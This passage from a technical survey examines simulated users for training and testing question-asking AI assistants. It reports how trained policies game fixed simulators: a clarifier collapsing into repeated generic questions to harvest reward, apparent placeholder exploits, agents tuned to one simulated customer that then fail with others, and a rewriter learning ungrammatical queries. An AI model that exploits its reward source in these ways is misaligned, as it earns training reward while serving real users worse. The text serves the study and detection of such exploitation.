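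Simulated users lose interest less often than people do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between a sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a simulator read the exchange so far and wrote the customer's next message. Customers who never bought showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages and 13.5% of the simulated ones. For customers who did buy, the simulated rate almost matched the real one. The customers were deciding whether to spend their own money, which makes the evidence stronger than role-play. But resisting a sales pitch is different from tiring of an assistant's questions about a trip one wants to take.

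Simulated users' phrasing is also predictable. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated searchers wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real ones. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, simulated and human customers wrote messages of similar length, but the simulated ones used polite words in 39.2% of their messages, about twice the human rate.

Better instructions have had limited success against these traits. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. It also now expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, compared with 6% for people. When Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, its average error fell to a fifth, but largely because simulated buyers had become too reluctant. Huang had more success by telling Luna to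 use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. In a test on 360 conversations, Luna then pushed back 12 percentage points more often after challenges than after endorsements, compared with 10 points for real users. The gain came mostly from Luna correcting its own position less often, and it still disputed incorrect challenges about as much as before.

### Successes that broke the simulator's rules

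A simulated user can also depart from its instructions. Zheng and colleagues had a judge model apply twelve yes-or-no checks to each conversation and counted any failure as a breach. Among conversations in which the agent succeeded, 48.1% to 60.6% contained a breach with five existing kinds of simulator, compared with 33.6% with their own method, ARGUS. ARGUS keeps the simulated user's unfinished goals in a list outside the language model, which must update the list before it writes each message.

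The checks cover several kinds of fault:

- inventing facts, mixing up orders or confirming something without any basis
- revealing information too early, exposing the instructions or accepting an option they rule out
- misunderstanding the goal, leaving part of it out or stopping too soon
- pretending not to know something, repeating the same message or leaving out the marker that ends the conversation

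Some of these faults make the agent's work harder, so the percentages overstate how many successes came from help the agent should not have had. But the most common fault was the second kind, which usually makes the task easier. It occurred in 39.3% to 46.6% of all shop conversations with the existing simulators and in 21.7% with ARGUS. The judge was less reliable on this check, scoring 0.60 for agreement with human annotators compared with 0.81 overall, where 1 is perfect.

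Realistic behaviour can also count as a breach. In one task, the simulated traveller was supposed to ask for an expensive hotel and then choose the cheapest one available. The agent offered two expensive hotels, and the traveller immediately took the cheaper one. The booking was correct, but the judge recorded a breach for the skipped step. Many real travellers would have skipped it too. Zheng and colleagues warn that an agent trained only on task success could learn to exploit such lapses, but they did not train one to test this.

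### Larger and newer models

Larger models are better at following the instructions given to a simulated user. With ordinary prompting, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 50.3 on Zheng and colleagues' overall measure of rule-following, and one with 235 billion scored 73.1. Even with the larger model, more than 40% of successes under the existing methods involved a broken rule.

Models' resemblance to people has not improved as steadily. On Zhou and colleagues' index, OpenAI's models rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but Google's fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and the later Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. Four models fine-tuned to imitate users or people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, partly because they followed the tasks poorly.

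The more recent models in Huang's comparison differ in which part of human behaviour they match. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements, so it responded to disagreement much as people do but pushed back about twice as often. The smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 was closer to the human rates, at 13.5% and 7.1%. These comparisons used only about 200 conversations. A newer model will not necessarily make the simulator more humanlike, and changing the model can itself change the results. When Seshadri and colleagues switched the simulated customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, the same agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%.

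### When a simulated user is good enough

An unrealistic simulator can still be useful for comparing assistants. *SimulatorArena* contains 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on mathematics problems or documents. The paper repeats the conversations with simulated users to check whether the assistants that people rated highly also do well in simulation. With a basic prompt, the rank correlation between human and simulated ratings was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents, where 1 means the same order. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator received a profile of the person's knowledge, preferences or habits.

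That is good enough for a rough ranking, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers drew each profile from the same conversation the simulator had to reproduce, and a developer has no such record of future users. More importantly for training, none of the nine assistants had learned from the simulator. A simulator may rank assistants like these correctly and still overrate one that has learned, over thousands of conversations, what earns reward from it.

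### The traits that matter for questions

For a question-asking policy, the most important trait of a simulated user is when it reveals its hidden goal. If the traveller to Lisbon mentions the budget and the wheelchair in the opening message, the assistant has nothing to ask, so it gets no practice at asking and can end up asking too little. If the traveller holds these details back but gives them all in reply to any generic question, the assistant can learn to ask badly by relying on such questions.

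A simulated traveller who never gets impatient and leaves encourages the assistant to ask too many questions, unless the reward penalises each one. If the simulated traveller agrees too readily, the assistant can guess that they need no step-free access, ask for confirmation and get a "yes" that a wheelchair user would never give.

Simulated users also invent answers. The existing simulators that Zheng and colleagues tested made up details in 12.0% to 25.2% of shop conversations. A simulated traveller with no instructions about seats might claim to want the aisle, which would make a pointless question look useful to a judge grading the assistant's questions.

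Matching a person's spelling and politeness probably matters less than matching how they interact. In *SimulatorArena*, copying only a person's writing style did little to bring the simulator's ratings closer to human ones. For mathematics, the best profile described how the person interacted, including how much they wrote, whether they asked for clarification and how they gave feedback.

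## How question-asking policies exploit a fixed simulated user

If a simulated user reveals its goal in reply to any generic question, an assistant can learn to ask only generic questions. Deng and colleagues saw this happen in their first training runs. They describe it in only one paragraph, without figures, but it is direct evidence that reinforcement learning exploits this weakness.

### A collapse into generic questions

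Deng and colleagues split the assistant's job in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, between two models. An agent looked up and changed orders. After each of the agent's actions, a clarifier read the conversation and decided whether to ask the customer a question. The researchers trained only the clarifier, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. At each point in a conversation, it produced eight candidates, each either a question or a decision not to ask. The simulated customer replied to every question, and the training software scored the exchange.

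The score, called the information reward, was the log-probability of the customer's goal after the exchange minus its log-probability before. Averaging over the goal's tokens (words or parts of words) makes long and short goals comparable. Choosing not to ask scored zero.

In one of their examples, a customer wants to exchange a pair of black sneakers for grey leather ones and pay with a particular gift card. The clarifier could ask either of two questions:

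| Question | What the reply added | Log-probability per token before | After | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still want the exchange? | Nothing new | −3.26 | −3.32 | −0.05 |
| How do you wish to pay? | The gift card's number | −3.26 | −2.62 | 0.65 |

The question about payment raised the typical probability of each token in the goal from 3.8% to 7.3%. The request for confirmation lowered it slightly, because it made the conversation longer without adding anything.

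This reward takes account of the question mainly through the reply. Deng and colleagues show this with Bayes' rule. Before the averaging over tokens, the reward equals

log [P(reply | goal, question) / P(reply | question)]

The reward is large when a customer with this goal is much more likely to give the reply than customers in general. A reply containing the gift card number meets this condition whether the clarifier asked about payment or just asked if there was anything else. The reward therefore favours targeted questions only if the simulated customer doesn't give such replies to generic questions.

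The simulated customer in the first training runs had instructions to follow a hidden brief, reveal information gradually, and say it didn't remember when asked for something the brief lacked. When asked "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", it tended to reveal the next part of its goal. The clarifier quickly learned to ask such questions repeatedly. This earned high rewards but produced unnatural, looping conversations, and Deng and colleagues report that the habit failed in more complex situations, where the assistant has to ask for precise details.

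Instructing the simulator to reveal information gradually probably contributed to the problem. The instruction is meant to make the simulator more realistic, since people rarely state everything at once. But a simulated customer that releases one detail at each prompt always has another to give, so the same question keeps earning rewards.

### Why generic questions win in training

Suppose the traveller to Lisbon has left out three details: the budget, the need for step-free access and the departure airport. The assistant may ask three questions. It gains 1 point for each detail it gets and loses 0.1 for each question it asks. A generic question gets a new detail from the simulated user every time, but from a person only 20% of the time. A targeted question gets one from either only 60% of the time, because the assistant sometimes asks about something that doesn't matter to the traveller,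 such as seats.

If a question succeeds with probability p, three of them have an expected reward of 3 × (p − 0.1):

| Policy | With the simulated user | With people | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three generic questions | 3 × (1 − 0.1) = 2.7 | 3 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Three targeted questions | 3 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1.5 | 3 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1.5 | 0 |

Training uses only the rewards in the first column, so it favours generic questions. With people, generic questions earn one fifth of the reward that targeted questions earn.

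Training favours generic questions once they succeed more than 60% of the time, even if the simulated user doesn't answer all of them. Raising the penalty per question doesn't help, because both policies ask three questions and lose the same reward. With a penalty above 0.6, targeted questions are no longer worth asking, while generic ones still are with this simulator.

The collapse can be quick because training scores each attempt against the average of its group. Suppose the assistant still prefers targeted questions, and only one of its eight candidates is generic. The generic question succeeds, as do four of the seven targeted ones. Each success earns 0.9 and each failure −0.1, so the average is 0.525. Subtracting this leaves +0.375 for each success and −0.625 for each failure. The generic question therefore scores +0.375, while the targeted ones average about −0.05. The update makes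 generic questions more likely, so the next group of eight will probably contain more of them.

Eventually all eight candidate questions may be generic. Each earns 0.9, so subtracting the average leaves zero, and nothing moves the assistant back towards targeted questions. Replacing the simulated user with a stricter one at this stage might not help, because if all eight generic questions fail, they again earn the same reward. The assistant can recover only if it still occasionally asks a targeted question that training can reward.

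### The strict simulator and its results

Deng and colleagues dealt with the problem by rewriting the simulated customer's instructions. The new, strict customer answers a vague question with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked". In the Lisbon example, this would reduce the success rate of generic questions from 100% to nearly zero, so targeted questions would succeed more often than generic ones.

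Another new rule suggests that the clarifier had found a second shortcut. If the clarifier sends placeholder text such as "Your concise and specific clarifying question to the user here", the customer must reply "Who are you talking to?" A clarifier could produce such text by copying a blank from its instructions instead of filling it in, and a cooperative customer might well have answered with another piece of its goal. Deng and colleagues don't say that the clarifier sent placeholders, but they probably wouldn't have added the rule otherwise.

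After training with the strict customer, they tested the clarifier with the standard, cooperative one:

| Clarifier | Retail tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained with the strict customer | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 |

The trained clarifier asked less than a third as many questions as the untrained one, so it had not learned to keep asking "Anything else?" indefinitely.

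The gain in completed tasks is small, at about two of the 115 retail tasks and one or two of the 50 airline tasks. This is partly because the agent, which had 8 billion parameters, failed most tasks even when the customer stated the whole goal at the start. Its average success rate in that setting was only 18.0%. A good question can also come too late. In one failed case, a customer wanted a better cabin for up to $600, and the clarifier asked whether that limit covered the upgrade or the whole trip, but the agent had already made the upgrade without the customer's consent.

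Stronger agents left more room for improvement. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, the trained clarifier raised the average from 33.3% to 39.7%, although an untrained clarifier with 8 billion parameters did almost as well, at 39.6%. All five agents did better with the trained clarifier than without one, and their combined average rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. This consistency makes the benefit more credible, though all five agents worked on the same 165 tasks.

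Another of the study's comparisons suggests that chance may substantially affect the scores. Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier on only the first half of the reward, the probability of the goal after the reply, and its average success rate was just 12.8%. But the eight candidates in a group share the same conversation, so the removed half is identical for all of them and cancels out when training subtracts the group's average. Both rewards should therefore rank the questions in the same order. The lower score probably comes from a difference in how the two versions treated a decision not to ask, or from ordinary variation between training runs. If variation between runs explains it, a difference of two or three points between clarifiers means little.

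More importantly, Deng and colleagues give no figures comparing training with the strict customer to training with the standard one, and their results leave out the clarifier that collapsed. Their main test could not have shown how much harm that clarifier would do to people, because the customer in the test followed the same cooperative instructions that had encouraged generic questions. A collapsed clarifier might even have scored well. A fair comparison would train one clarifier with each kind of customer, then test both with people, or at least with a simulator that neither had encountered in training.

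Their evidence is therefore stronger for the existence of the exploit than for how much damage it does or how well the cure works. The collapse also doesn't always happen. In *InfoPO* (2026), which also rewards information gained, generic questions made up only 12.4% of the best-rewarded turns. M R and colleagues instructed their simulated user never to volunteer details, and the assistant they trained with it went on to help people.

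### A simulated customer that was too predictable

Deng and colleagues identified the trait their clarifier exploited. In other cases, the only sign of exploitation is that an assistant keeps improving with its training partner while getting worse with others. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this "user-simulator hacking" in *LOGIGEN* and test whether a more predictable simulator encourages it.

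The agents trained on customer-service tasks that required making the right changes to a database, for example by booking a trip within a company's travel rules. The training software computed the reward by comparing the resulting database with the correct final version. No judge model read the conversation, so an agent could not get reward by sounding as if it had done the job. Any trick it learned had to work on the simulated customer or the database.

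Zeng and colleagues varied the customer's *temperature*, which controls how random a language model's wording is. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token and draws one. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them all to add up to 1. Suppose that at a temperature of 1.0 the customer begins a reply with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Okay" 40% of the time, so "Sure" is 1.5 times as likely. At a temperature of 0.1, "Sure" becomes 1.5^10, or about 58, times as likely as "Okay", and the customer begins with it 98% of the time.

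DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training runs, at a temperature of 0.1 in one and 1.0 in the other. Both agents started from the same 32-billion-parameter model. Zeng and colleagues tested them at successive points in training on τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer.

| Measure | Trained at temperature 0.1 | Trained at temperature 1.0 |
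|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | Rose faster and higher | Lower |
| Test with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Stayed high | Stable |
| Retail test with GPT-4.1 | Peaked near steps 600 to 700, then fell sharply | Stable or improving, and eventually better |

Zeng and colleagues treat the higher training reward at 0.1 as a likely sign of exploitation, but it is weak evidence by itself. A customer with less random wording may also make fewer mistakes, which would make the tasks easier for any agent.

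The agent served customers simulated by GPT-4.1 better at step 700 than at the end of training, so the additional training had reduced its ability to serve them. It could still do the tasks, since it did well on them with customers simulated by DeepSeek-V3.2. Its behaviour had become too closely adapted to one simulated customer.

That could be an extreme case of narrow coverage, because an agent that receives almost the same replies thousands of times may lose the ability to handle others. Zeng and colleagues instead suggest that the agent exploited the customer by learning prompts that drew hints or favourable replies, but they don't identify any such prompt.

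Zeng and colleagues also didn't test the agents with people. GPT-4.1 is another simulated customer, and an agent that does well with both models may still do badly with a person. They plot the results on a graph without giving the exact size of the fall, and they describe the sharp decline specifically for retail tasks.

Even so, a developer who looked only at the training reward, or who tested only with DeepSeek-V3.2, would have kept the later and worse agent. The main results in *LOGIGEN* have the same weakness, because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. The best model completed 79.5% of the τ²-bench tasks, compared with 40.7% for the model it started from, but several rival systems in the same comparison faced GPT-4.1 instead. The main model did train with the customer at a temperature of 1.0, the setting that held up better, but its score does not measure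 how well it would do with a different partner.

A similar experiment from before the era of large language models found a much larger gap. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) compared an older simulator, which works through an agenda of goals, with a neural network that had learned from recorded dialogues. It trained five policies with each simulator:

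| Trained with | Success with the agenda-based simulator | Success with the neural simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-based simulator | 99.5% | 45.5% |
| Neural simulator | 94.0% | 96.6% |

A developer who had only the agenda-based simulator would have thought the problem was solved. Almost all of the loss occurs when policies trained with that simulator are tested with the neural one. This fits narrow coverage at least as well as exploitation, since the paper describes the neural simulator as realistic and diverse enough to prepare a policy for both. However, policies trained with the neural simulator also showed signs of overfitting, and the paper suggests that they may have learned to exploit some of its shortcomings.

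### Questions written for one listener

The clearest record of what a policy can learn from a frozen partner comes from *Ask the Right Questions* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2017), which placed a question rewriter between the user and a program that finds answers in short passages of text. The answering program was already trained and stayed fixed. The rewriter reworded each question, submitted it, and received a reward based on how many words the program's answer shared with the correct one.

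The questions were clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which the dataset had already reduced to keywords. Before it trained for reward, the rewriter had learned to translate and paraphrase, and it produced mostly well-formed questions. Its wording then changed a great deal:

| Version | Example | Average answer score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original clue | Gandhi was deeply influenced by this count who wrote "War and Peace" | Not tested |
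| Keywords in the dataset | gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace | 34.6 |
| Rewriter before training for reward | Who influenced count wrote war? | 31.0 |
| Rewriter after training for reward | What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace? | 36.8 |

The scores are averages over the whole test set. The rewriter stopped writing fluent English because its strange questions got better answers than the bare keywords did, and its more natural ones got worse answers. When the full system submitted twenty rewrites and another model picked the best answer, the score rose to 45.6.

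Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2018) examine the new language in detail in a companion paper, *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent*. After training, 99.8% of the rewrites began with "What is name", compared with only nine of about 12,000 before training. This may be because nearly all the answers were names of some kind. The rewriter also repeated important words, which made them more likely to match words in the passage. Sometimes it invented forms such as "densey" for "dense", which the answering program could still use because it processed words partly by their letters.

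Some of these habits are sensible. Search engines have long given more weight to informative words and reduced words to their stems, and the rewriter learned versions of both techniques. But it became worse at ordinary paraphrasing, and its score fell from 11.4 to 8.6 on a separate test that compares rewritten picture captions with human ones.

The strange questions worked here because of how the answering program processed text. The reward came from comparing each answer with the correct one, so giving the answers a private meaning would not have increased it. The gibberish that Cogswell and colleagues found in their guessing game was different, because there the program that asked the questions could give the answers a private meaning.

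Buck and colleagues also describe a failure that resembles the collapse into "Anything else?" The rewriter could learn to send the same meaningless question whatever the clue was. This earned a fair reward because the answering program relied heavily on what answers usually look like, and could often produce a plausible one without using the question. Buck and colleagues usually prevented this by also rewarding the rewriter for varied choices. In both cases, the partner gave useful replies to questions that contained almost no information, so the policy could gain little extra reward by asking better ones.

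The rewriter's odd English did no harm because the rewriter would work with the same frozen program after training. Buck and colleagues chose this arrangement because they wanted the rewriter to learn to communicate with a system it could not change. The same adaptation becomes exploitation only when the frozen partner is a substitute for someone else, such as a traveller, who would not understand the question "What is name budget budget?"

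A developer would notice that question at once, and a fluency check would probably catch it too. The exploit that Deng and colleagues found is harder to detect this way, because "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" is fluent English and reasonable to ask once. The question becomes suspicious only when the assistant keeps asking it, or when a less helpful partner answers "No, that's all".

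## Testing whether a gain survives a change of partner

To find out whether an assistant relies on a question like this, a developer can change its partner and leave the assistant as it is. A full test has six steps:

1. Freeze the assistant, so that it can't adapt to the partners in the test.
2. Pair every *checkpoint*, a copy saved at some point in training, with the training partner and with held-out partners, which the assistant never met in training.
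3. Run the untrained assistant with the same partners and subtract its scores.
4. Count the targeted and generic questions, and how often each kind obtains a missing detail.
5. Ask outsiders to read some of the transcripts.
6. Run a trial with people.

The first four steps need no people, so a developer can repeat them throughout training. All partners should draw on the same set of hidden goals, none of which the assistant has trained on. Otherwise a poor score with a held-out partner could reflect harder goals. It also helps to save one partner for the end, because picking the checkpoint that does best with a certain partner tunes the assistant to that partner.

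### What the transfer gap measures

Write J for the frozen assistant's average reward with a given partner or group of partners. The transfer gap is then

gap = J(training partner) − J(partners met in use)

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues show that the gap depends on which conversations earn the reward. Let p(c) be the probability of a conversation c with the training partner, and q(c) its average probability across the partners the assistant meets in use. Their ratio is w(c) = q(c) / p(c). The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of its messages. Because the assistant is frozen, its messages contribute the same factors to p and q, so these cancel and the ratio depends only on the partners' replies.

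Let R be the reward and E the average over conversations with the training partner. Weighting each of these conversations by its ratio gives the average reward in use, E[wR]. Therefore

gap = E[R] − E[wR] = E[R(1 − w)]

The probabilities q add up to 1, so w averages 1 and 1 − w averages 0. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here the second part is zero, which leaves

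gap = Cov(R, 1 − w)

The gap is positive when the conversations that earn the most reward tend to become rarer with new partners. Suppose training produces two types of conversation equally often:

| Simulated traveller's behaviour | Share in training | Reward | Ratio | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists every detail at the first prompt | 50% | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Answers only what the assistant asks | 50% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 80% |

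The average reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 in training and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52 in use, so the gap is 0.18. The covariance gives the same result. For the first type, the reward is 0.3 above the training average and 1 − w is 0.6. For the second, the reward is 0.3 below the average and 1 − w is −0.6. Both products are 0.18, so their average is too. If the reward were 0.7 for both types, the gap would be zero, however much the partners' habits differed.

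The derivation requires the training partner to have some chance of giving every reply that the new partners give. Wang and colleagues state the reverse condition, which isn't enough. If real travellers sometimes answer "not sure, what do people usually pay?" and the simulator never could, those conversations have no ratio and the formula leaves them out. A language model with some randomness in its wording gives almost any reply at least a tiny probability, so the formula usually holds in principle.

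Reweighting training transcripts by how likely they would be with the new partner is a poor way to estimate the gap, because the likelihood ratios multiply across replies. If each of ten replies is half as likely with the new partner, the ratio for the whole conversation is 0.5^10, or about 0.001. Other conversations can have very large ratios, and a few of these would dominate the estimate. Running new conversations with the new partner is more reliable.

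Wang and colleagues treat exploitation as earning reward mainly in conversations that are unlikely with other partners. But narrow coverage can produce the same gap.

### Subtracting the untrained assistant's score

A new partner can lower the score just by being more difficult. Suh and colleagues found that their untrained assistant scored between 60.9 and 68.5 out of 100, depending on the simulator, and they warn against comparing scores from different simulators.

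An easier partner causes the opposite error. In *InfoPO*, an agent trained with GPT-4o-mini as its user scored 17.3% on τ²-bench with that user and 21.5% with GPT-4.1. The study presents this as evidence that the training transfers to other users, but it also notes that a stronger simulated user makes fewer mistakes that spoil the task. It gives no score for the untrained agent with GPT-4.1, so that agent might have improved just as much.

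The remedy is to compare gains:

gain with a partner = J(trained assistant) − J(untrained assistant)

Here are two possible results for an assistant whose score with its training simulator rises from 0.50 to 0.80:

| Assistant | With the training simulator | With a held-out partner | Gain with the held-out partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.50 | 0.40 | |
| Trained, result A | 0.80 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
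| Trained, result B | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

In result A the transfer gap is 0.25, but 0.10 of that existed before training. The assistant kept half of its gain, which fits narrow coverage. It learned some of what the new partner requires, but not all of it. In result B the assistant did worse with the new partner than it had before training. This points to exploitation, because an assistant that only lacked practice with the new partner should do about as well as before.

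A score that rises and then falls during training also points to exploitation. For example, Zeng and colleagues' customer-service agent got worse with GPT-4.1 while still doing well with its training partner. *InfoPO* measures such a fall as the best score at any checkpoint minus the score at the last one, averaged over training runs. To detect exploitation, a developer would compute this separately for each held-out partner.

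This measure is positive even when the assistant has not got worse, because the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, which is about what 280 conversations give when half of them succeed. The best score will then exceed the last by 4.6 points on average. Picking the best checkpoint on half of the tasks and measuring the fall on the other half avoids this bias.

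Neither sign is proof. Long training on one style of reply can weaken an assistant's other skills without teaching it to exploit the simulator. An assistant can also show a positive gain if it exploits the simulator in some conversations and asks good questions in the rest.

A more direct test changes only the suspect trait. If the over-helpful simulator in the earlier Lisbon calculation instead answers every generic question with "No, that's all", the reward for three generic questions falls from 2.7 to −0.3, while three targeted ones still earn 1.5. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain this drop, because the partner is otherwise unchanged.

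### Counting targeted and generic questions

A developer has to know what the assistant is doing to choose a trait to remove, and *InfoPO* includes a count that helps with this. Its information reward compares how probable the assistant's next action is when the assistant sees the user's reply with how probable it is when a placeholder replaces that reply. A long, rambling reply might change the next action a lot without supplying anything the task needs, so the researchers checked whether the reward encouraged broad questions.

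They counted a question as targeted if it asked for at least one item on a predefined list, such as an order number or an email address, and as generic if it was an opener such as "Could you tell me more?" They then compared the average reward of the two kinds, both overall and between pairs of questions with replies of similar length.

They did this for the full method and for a version without its *gate*, which reduces the weight of the information reward when attempts at the same task differ in success:

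| Measure | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the best-rewarded 10% of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the same turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward of a targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward of a generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Targeted minus generic, at matched reply length | 0.319 | −0.055 |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

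With the gate, matching the replies by length doubled the advantage of targeted questions, from 0.156 to 0.319. Generic questions had probably drawn longer replies, which raised their reward. Without the gate, targeted questions had no advantage left, and the conversations became longer. A developer who looked only at the total information reward could have missed this change.

The count can miss exploitation because it classifies questions by their wording. "You don't need step-free access, do you?" counts as a targeted question, but with a simulator that agrees to everything, it is as exploitable as "Anything else?" The study also used only one simulated user for the count.

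Repeating the test with held-out partners shows which kind of question loses its value. In the Lisbon calculation, only the generic questions would be less useful with people than with the simulated partner.

### Measures that move with the simulator

Changing the simulator can affect one measure of an assistant and leave another almost unchanged. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested this with conversations in which a simulated user presses an assistant for agreement or reassurance. They measured *sycophancy*, which includes giving in to pressure and offering praise that the facts don't support, and failures of validation, such as ignoring or distorting feelings the user had shared.

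They paired three assistants with three simulators, using 100 scenarios for each kind of failure. The same judge model marked every conversation.

| Assistant | Failure | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as user | Gemma-4-26B as user | GPT-6 Astra as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Sycophancy | 42% | 38% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sycophancy | 67% | 70% | 72% |
| GLM 5.3 | Sycophancy | 57% | 62% | 64% |
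| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Validation | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Validation | 40% | 54% | 63% |
| GLM 5.3 | Validation | 10% | 12% | 31% |

Between the first simulator and the last, sycophancy hardly changed, but validation failures rose by more than 20 points for every assistant. The researchers examined 28 scenarios that the DeepSeek assistant passed with the first simulator and failed with GPT-6 Astra. Astra raised the personal stakes and returned to painful feelings over several turns, so a detached reply became a clear failure. The weaker first simulator asked tidier, more analytical questions.

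Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran the DeepSeek assistant three times on 100 validation scenarios with the same set-up, it failed 11%, 15% and 22% of them. A rise from 17% to 25% is therefore weak evidence of an effect, while a rise to 42% is much stronger evidence. The two measures are also not fully comparable, because the assistants had ordinary instructions in the sycophancy scenarios and instructions to put accuracy first in the others.

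Pulipaka and colleagues did not train any of these assistants, so the rise in failures from 17% to 42% came from the change of simulator alone. A developer who saw the same rise after training might well suspect exploitation. The three assistants ranked in the same order with every simulator, so comparing assistants with the same partner was safer than treating any single score as absolute. Even if a question-asking assistant's rate of task success holds steady, the number of questions it asks, or the user's patience with them, may change.

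### Held-out partners with the same habits

A simulator can be new to the assistant and still share the training partner's faults. Wang and colleagues required their held-out partners to share no parameters, instructions or reward rules with the training system. But models from two different companies can meet this requirement and still be similarly cooperative and explicit, because each company trained its model to be a helpful assistant.

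Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, compared simulators on τ-bench with GPT-5.5 as the agent. They put its success rate at 63.6% with people and between 82.4% and 84.4% with the three leading general models they tested as customers, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The rates with the three simulators were within two points of each other, but all were about 20 points too high. A developer who trained with one of these simulators and tested with the other two would have found almost no gap.

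The true error may be smaller, because the figure for people is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues measured on the same benchmark with an older agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the difference comes from the newer agent being better. Reuse would not change how closely the three simulators agreed.

Two small general models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, erred in the other direction, lowering the agent's success by 16.0 and 14.9 points. The fine-tuned simulators had smaller errors, of at most 10.3 points. It therefore makes sense to choose different kinds of held-out partners, including at least one trained on messages people wrote.

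Adding more partners of the same kind helps little. Suppose each simulator's score differs from the score with people by a random error, and the errors of any two simulators have a correlation of r. Averaging k simulators is then as informative as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

simulators with unrelated errors. For nine simulators and a correlation of 0.8, this is 9 / 7.4, or about 1.2. If all nine also err in the same direction on average, no amount of averaging removes that part.

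Phan and colleagues tested their trained agents with nine unseen simulators, and agents trained with the team's own simulator beat those trained with GPT-5.5 every time. Five of the nine were general-purpose assistants and four were specialised simulators, which makes the evidence stronger than if all nine had been of one kind. The comparison shows which training partner was better for these tests, but because it included neither the untrained agent nor people, it doesn't show how much either agent gained from training or whether people would notice.

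### Outside readers

Reading transcripts can reveal cases where the software recorded a success but the conversation doesn't show one. In Wang and colleagues' telephone-sales task, the agent tried to get a customer's consent to further contact on WeChat, a messaging app. The simulated customer recorded its decision as a label, separate from what it said. Two annotators read 200 conversations and judged whether the customer's words amounted to consent. They didn't know the label or which method had trained the agent.

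Each annotator agreed with the label in 92% of conversations, and they agreed with each other in 88%. A reader could therefore see most of the recorded successes in the conversations. The annotators did not judge whether an actual customer would have consented.

A full transcript can hide a private code, because the reply reveals what the question meant. If a simulated traveller answers "Any preferences?" with "Under 400 euros", a reader may assume that the question was about money. A stricter version of the test would show outsiders only the conversation up to the question and ask them what information it requests. If they mention seats and hotels while the simulated traveller always gives a budget, the pair probably has a convention that outsiders don't share. The best transcripts to test are those in which the assistant earned a high reward with its training partner on goals where it failed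 with other partners.

### How many people a trial needs

In a common kind of trial, people compare the trained assistant with the untrained one and choose the better. If training made no difference, each would win about half the time. To detect a true win rate of P, the number of independent choices must be about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(P(1 − P))) / (P − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which is called its *power*. Detecting a win rate of 55% takes about 780 choices, and detecting 60% takes about 195. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the size of the trial.

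Several choices by the same person give less information than the same number of choices by different people, because someone who likes long answers tends to prefer the same assistant each time. If each person makes m choices and any two of them have a correlation of r, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1) × r times as many choices. With five choices each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the trial needs about 1,400 choices from 280 people.

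Suh and colleagues had at least 90 people and 450 choices for each pair of assistants. They calculated their margins of error by resampling whole conversations, which keeps each person's choices together. Even if all 450 choices were independent, a trial this size would detect a 55% win rate only about 56% of the time, so it could find "no significant difference" when there is a small but real gain.

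Preferences do not show whether the assistant found out what the person needed. A trial can test this by giving people goals that the assistant can't see and scoring the outcome with the same reward as in training. Using the same reward also lets researchers calculate the transfer gap. The drawback, as in the human trials on τ-bench, is that the goals aren't the participants' own.

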